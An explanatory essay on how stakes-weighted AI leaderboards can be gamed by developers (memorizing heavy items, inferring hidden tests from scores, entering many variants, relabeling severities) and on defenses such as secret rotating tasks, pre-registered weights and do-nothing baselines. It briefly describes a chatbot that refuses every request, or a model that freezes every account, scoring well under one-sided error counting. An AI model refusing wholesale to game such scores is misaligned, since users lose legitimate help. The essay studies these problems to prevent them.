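A program that decides payments or penalties needs a single rule. Medicare, for example, can't penalize a hospital under one set of weights and spare it under another. One official number also gives developers a clear target, but that target has to stay fixed. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues note that Medicare generally announced changes to its penalty rules after the grading period had ended, when hospitals could no longer respond.

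The argument against any official number is that it makes one opinion about harm look like a measurement. *The problem with composite indicators* argues that few hospitals do equally well in every area, so different weights might give a hospital almost any rank. NHS England declined to weight the questions in its patient experience score because it found no robust, objective evidence for any weights. The article points out that this objection applies to equal weights too. Publishing no total would avoid the problem, but many readers would probably calculate a plain average themselves.

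An official number therefore makes sense where one institution must make a decision and can defend the weights it announces beforehand. The same error can have very different consequences for different users of a public AI leaderboard, so the leaderboard would do better to publish each model's results at every severity level, along with rankings under several sets of weights. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* does something similar for the expert survey. By default, it sorts risks by the share of "catastrophic" ratings, and readers can switch to mean severity or the full distribution. The default still matters because many readers will never change it, and developers can quote whichever ranking favors their models.

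## How could a stakes-weighted leaderboard be gamed, and what would prevent it?

Developers could game a stakes-weighted leaderboard by memorizing the most heavily weighted items, gambling on them, entering many variants of one model, influencing the weights, or favoring errors that aren't counted. Evaluators can prevent most of this by spreading the weight over many secret items, setting the rules before anyone sees results, and including failures to act in the error count. Stopping developers from neglecting whatever receives little weight is harder.

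### Neglecting what carries little weight

A forecaster graded only on the twCRPS above a threshold has little reason to forecast well below it. In *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can worsen the rest of the forecast. Using two-day wind forecasts for 124 UK weather stations, they trained a statistical correction that turns an ensemble's mean and spread into a full probability distribution. They trained one version to minimize the ordinary CRPS and others to minimize the twCRPS above the local 80th or 90th percentile of wind speed.

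Training on the twCRPS improved the twCRPS on later data by an average of about 0.8% with the threshold at the 80th percentile and 1.3% with it at the 90th. But with the 90th-percentile threshold and a truncated normal distribution, the ordinary CRPS got 3.64% worse. The CRPS is also the larger of the two scores, so the forecasts lost more accuracy below the threshold than they gained above it.

Wessel and colleagues also trained a version on the CRPS plus 20 times the twCRPS, which gives thresholds below the 90th percentile a weight of 1 and those above it a weight of 21. This version kept nearly all of the gain in the tail, and its CRPS was only 1.58% worse. Even this small relative weight on ordinary winds prevented more than half of the damage to the CRPS. Averaging the distributions from the two kinds of training had a similar effect.

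Weighting by outcome did more harm. A version trained on a CRPS that gave more weight to windy outcomes had a 26% better CRPS on the windiest cases, but its Brier score for whether such winds would occur was 18% worse because it predicted them far too often.

Developers of general AI models face the same choice when they decide what to work on. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models how developers divide resources among capabilities in response to a fixed evaluation. As a simple case, suppose that progress in each category grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The developer then scores highest by dividing effort in proportion to the squares of the weights. If equally large categories of minor, moderate and severe failures have weights of 1, 8 and 24, the developer spends 0.2% of the effort on minor failures, 10% on moderate ones and 90% on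 severe ones.

Focusing on severe cases is a good use of effort if the weights are right for everyone. But a user who rarely faces those cases gets a model that nobody tried to improve on the cases they do face. Evaluators can limit this problem by giving every item some weight and publishing the unweighted score next to the weighted one.

### Memorizing the heavy items

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many parts of a benchmark a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. It assumes that training on a part raises the model's score there to 100% and changes nothing else, which favors the cheater. If the leaderboard uses a plain average, the developer needs the fewest parts by starting with those where the model has the most room to improve and adding more until the gains cover the gap to the leader. For the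 typical model among 22 tested on MMLU, this took 16 of the 57 subjects.

With weights, the developer would multiply each possible gain by its weight before choosing which to pursue. Take the earlier test in which 10 of 1,000 items have a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1. If all items counted equally, a model that trails by 18 points would have to memorize 180 answers it now gets wrong to catch up. With these weights, each heavy item is worth 9.1 points, so the model would need to memorize only two heavy items it now gets wrong.

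Ranking models by their average win rate against other models makes cheating harder. To cheat on MMLU, the typical model would then have to train on 44.5 subjects. But a win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison, which is partly why HELM, a widely used suite of language-model tests, switched to mean scores in 2025. Ranking by win rate also wouldn't help much if a few items still carried most of the weight.

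The more direct defense is to keep the heavy items secret, as NOHARM does with most of its cases, and to replace them regularly. Secrecy alone is not enough, because a developer who runs a model on its own servers sees every question the evaluator sends. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point this out about LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. When they raised the share of the site's data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

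### Learning from the scores

Even if no question leaks, published scores reveal information about the hidden test. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, demonstrated this with an attack that requires no new AI model. They built thousands of "routers", each sending every question at random to one of two existing models. They submitted the routers to a test, kept those with promising feedback and combined them by majority vote.

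The experiment used four benchmarks and two kinds of feedback. In one, the leaderboard showed only new records in the total score. In the other, it showed each entry's results by task, unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The combined router came first on the reused test in 49% of trials when the attacker saw only record totals, and in 95% when the attacker saw results by task. It never came first on fresh questions from the same benchmark, so all of these wins were false.

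This is a drawback of publishing results for each severity level and rankings under several sets of weights. Each new set of weights adds another way to rank first, and Allouah and Duchi prove that the problem can arise even if the evaluator fixes all the weights in advance. Still, the attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions and five to ten categories. With only a few categories, the test size needed in the worst case grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Allouah and Duchi also cite a review of over 100 machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting from ordinary use. If a leaderboard has three severity levels and a few entries per developer, the evaluator can probably publish all three results safely, provided they round the results and replace questions from time to time.

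### Gambling for first place

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts if forecasters want the best expected score, but not necessarily if they want to finish first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who care about rank typically want to exaggerate.

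Andrew Landgraf did this in a 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball games, which he won. He modeled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then looked for the entry most likely to win a prize.

The incentive to distort forecasts fades as the number of questions grows. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster in a five-question contest against 30 others. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time after distorting two of the five. In contests with more than about ten questions, distorting one forecast gained much less.

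Heavy weights undo that protection. If 99 questions have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about four, so the contest is about as easy to gamble on as one with four questions. Suppose the heavy question asks about a catastrophe, and models A and B both estimate its chance at 10%. On the other questions, A trails B by half a point on the weighted Brier score. If both report 10%, A is certain to lose. If A rules the catastrophe out by reporting 0%, it gains a point on B whenever the catastrophe doesn't happen, so it wins 90% of the time, and no other report gives it a better chance.

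A developer who can enter two variants does even better. If one reports 0% and the other 30%, the first beats B if there is no catastrophe and the second beats B if there is. The developer is therefore certain to beat B, even though both forecasts are worse than B's.

### Can a lottery restore honesty?

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Such a rule has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to a forecast will make no difference. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts improve the odds. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

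1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The chance of winning rises in a straight line with a proper score, so honesty maximizes it. In the example above, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if she honestly reports 80%, but only 49.4% if she reports 95%.

The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses, because nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is 10% in a field of 20. Witkowski and colleagues therefore also propose holding a separate lottery for each question and ranking forecasters by the number they win. With enough questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to come first. Honesty remains the best strategy if forecasters believe the questions are independent. An evaluator could give an important question more weight by counting its lottery 100 times, but then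 a single random draw would decide most of the ranking.

Lotteries are also better suited to prize money than to reputation. Anyone can calculate the ordinary scores and announce who really came first, and Sempere and Lawsen warn that the value of being known as the best can outweigh the prize. An AI leaderboard would do better to spread the weight over many important questions and report a tie whenever the difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

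### Choosing after seeing the results

Developers can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues found that LMArena let some companies do this privately. Meta tested 27 versions in the lead-up to its Llama 4 launch in 2025.

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the AI company where many of them work. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The confidence intervals within each pair overlapped, so luck alone could explain the gaps. If these were 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high.

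Luck matters more when a few items carry most of the weight. Suppose a model passes each item 60% of the time, at random. On a test of 1,000 equally weighted items, the best of ten identical entries would score about 2.4 points too high on average. If ten of those items carried 91% of the weight, the best entry would score about 21 points too high.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every result, forbid withdrawals and cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. Even if every result is published, a developer can still gain by submitting extra copies, because each is another chance to come first, as Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. They propose that developers rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. In the Cohere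 experiment, if the developer had ranked the copy that scored 1052 first, both copies would have received 1052. If it had ranked the other copy first, the scores would have stood. Either way, the developer's best score is the one its first choice earned, so submitting the second copy doesn't raise it.

Someone who knows the results can also choose weights or severity labels that favor a particular agent. In the earlier comparison of two agents on 300 tasks, B led once each severity level counted more than about 1.5 times as much as the one below it, so A's developer could put A ahead by arguing for a ratio of 1.4. Changing the labels is even harder to notice. With weights of 1, 8 and 24, A trailed by 118 weighted points. If six severe tasks that B passed and A failed were relabeled as minor, B would lose 138 points and A would lead.

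Labelers should therefore finish before the first model runs, and the evaluator should publish the weights at the same time. If the tasks are secret, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the label file so that outsiders can later check that nobody changed it. Corrections should wait until the next round. These rules are harder to follow on a leaderboard that never closes. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes one that updates continuously and weights each test by its quality. If the reviewers who judge quality know how each model did, they can change the ranking by praising one test and criticizing another.

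### Moving errors to where nobody counts them

A chatbot that refuses every request, or a medical model that recommends every test, gets a perfect score from an evaluator who counts only one kind of error.

Counting both kinds of error doesn't completely solve the problem, because steep weights can make the lighter error count for almost nothing. In the earlier test of two classifiers at a threshold of 0.05, blocking everything would prevent the better classifier's 5 misses but add 350 false alarms. Someone who considers a miss worse than 70 false alarms would therefore have to rank a chatbot that blocks everything above one that uses this classifier.

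A leaderboard should therefore include baselines that do nothing, refuse everything or approve everything. NOHARM, for example, includes a do-nothing baseline. If one of these baselines ranks near the top, readers need to know whether the weights are too steep or none of the models is safe enough to use.

Forecasters can improve their average score by skipping hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better, should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, because even forecasting the exact probability gives an expected score above 0.16. On a stakes-weighted leaderboard, this could mean skipping the uncertain questions about war. Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring an answer to every question, or scoring each blank as if the forecaster had given the crowd's median forecast. The second option gives a respectable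 score to someone who answers no questions, so the leaderboard should also list the crowd's forecast as a baseline.

### Would it help to draw the weights at random?

If developers target whatever carries the most weight, an evaluator might keep the weights secret, or draw them at random after everyone has submitted. For a score that adds up weighted results, the expected value is

E[Σ wᵢsᵢ] = Σ E[wᵢ] sᵢ,

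where sᵢ is the result on item i and wᵢ is its random weight. A developer who wants the best expected score can simply treat the average weights as the real ones. If the weight on severe failures is equally likely to be 10, 24 or 38, the best strategy is the same as for a fixed weight of 24, and minor failures get just as little attention.

Random weights stop developers from targeting particular items. Suppose the evaluator names 200 severe items and, after submission, randomly draws ten to receive a weight of 1,000, while every other item on the test keeps a weight of 1. Memorizing one of the 200 then adds only 0.46 points on average, so closing an 18-point gap takes about 39 items instead of two.

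But the evaluator can get the same protection without a draw by giving all 200 items their average weight of about 51. Every model's expected score stays the same, and the effective sample size rises from 12 to about 230. The draw only adds luck, which helps anyone who gambles for first place or enters many copies. A draw makes sense mainly when tests are too expensive to run in full. An evaluator with thousands of secret tasks could draw a few hundred after submissions close and run every model on the same ones.

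### A protocol for one leaderboard

Suppose several banks want to rank AI agents that handle customers' accounts. A misspelled name is a minor failure, a wrong fee is moderate, and failing to freeze a stolen card is severe. The banks have agreed on weights of 1, 8 and 24, which already account for how often each kind of task comes up. With these weights, the test's 200 minor, 300 moderate and 500 severe tasks have an effective sample size of about 690. Each severe task is worth 0.16% of the total, so an agent would have to memorize about 110 of them to close an 18-point gap.

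| Rule | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers finish before any agent runs, and the banks publish the weights and a fingerprint of the labels | Changing weights or labels to suit the results | Lobbying for favorable weights beforehand |
| The tasks are secret, run on the banks' own machines where possible, and a third of the severe ones change each round | Memorizing heavy tasks | Training on very similar tasks |
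| Each developer enters at most two agents, ranks them in advance and can't withdraw them; a lucky second choice can't raise the developer's best score | Publishing only the luckiest of many entries | Entering more agents through a partner company |
| Developers see one rounded score per severity level, once per round | Learning the hidden test from thousands of scores | Slow learning over many rounds |
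| Failing to act counts as heavily as a wrong action that does the same harm, and the table includes an agent that does nothing and one that freezes every account | Refusing or freezing everything | Causing harm that nobody listed |
| Agents tie unless a 95% interval for their difference excludes zero | Most of the gain from gambling on a few tasks | Advertising a tie as a win |
| The plain score appears next to the weighted one | Hiding poor results on minor tasks | Neglecting them anyway |

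The banks also rerun older agents on each round's new tasks, because otherwise a change in rank could just mean that the tasks had become easier. They publish the retired tasks with their labels so that customers and competitors can dispute a label.

The agents in this example only pass or fail. If they also gave probabilities, such as the chance that a payment is fraudulent, the banks would score those with a proper scoring rule and pay any prize by lottery.

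The largest remaining problem is that developers can ignore the 200 minor tasks and lose very little, because those tasks make up only 1.4% of the weighted score. The banks could give these tasks more weight, but then the score would no longer reflect what the banks think the failures cost. A bank whose customers mostly complain about misspelled names should look at the results for minor tasks instead of the overall ranking.
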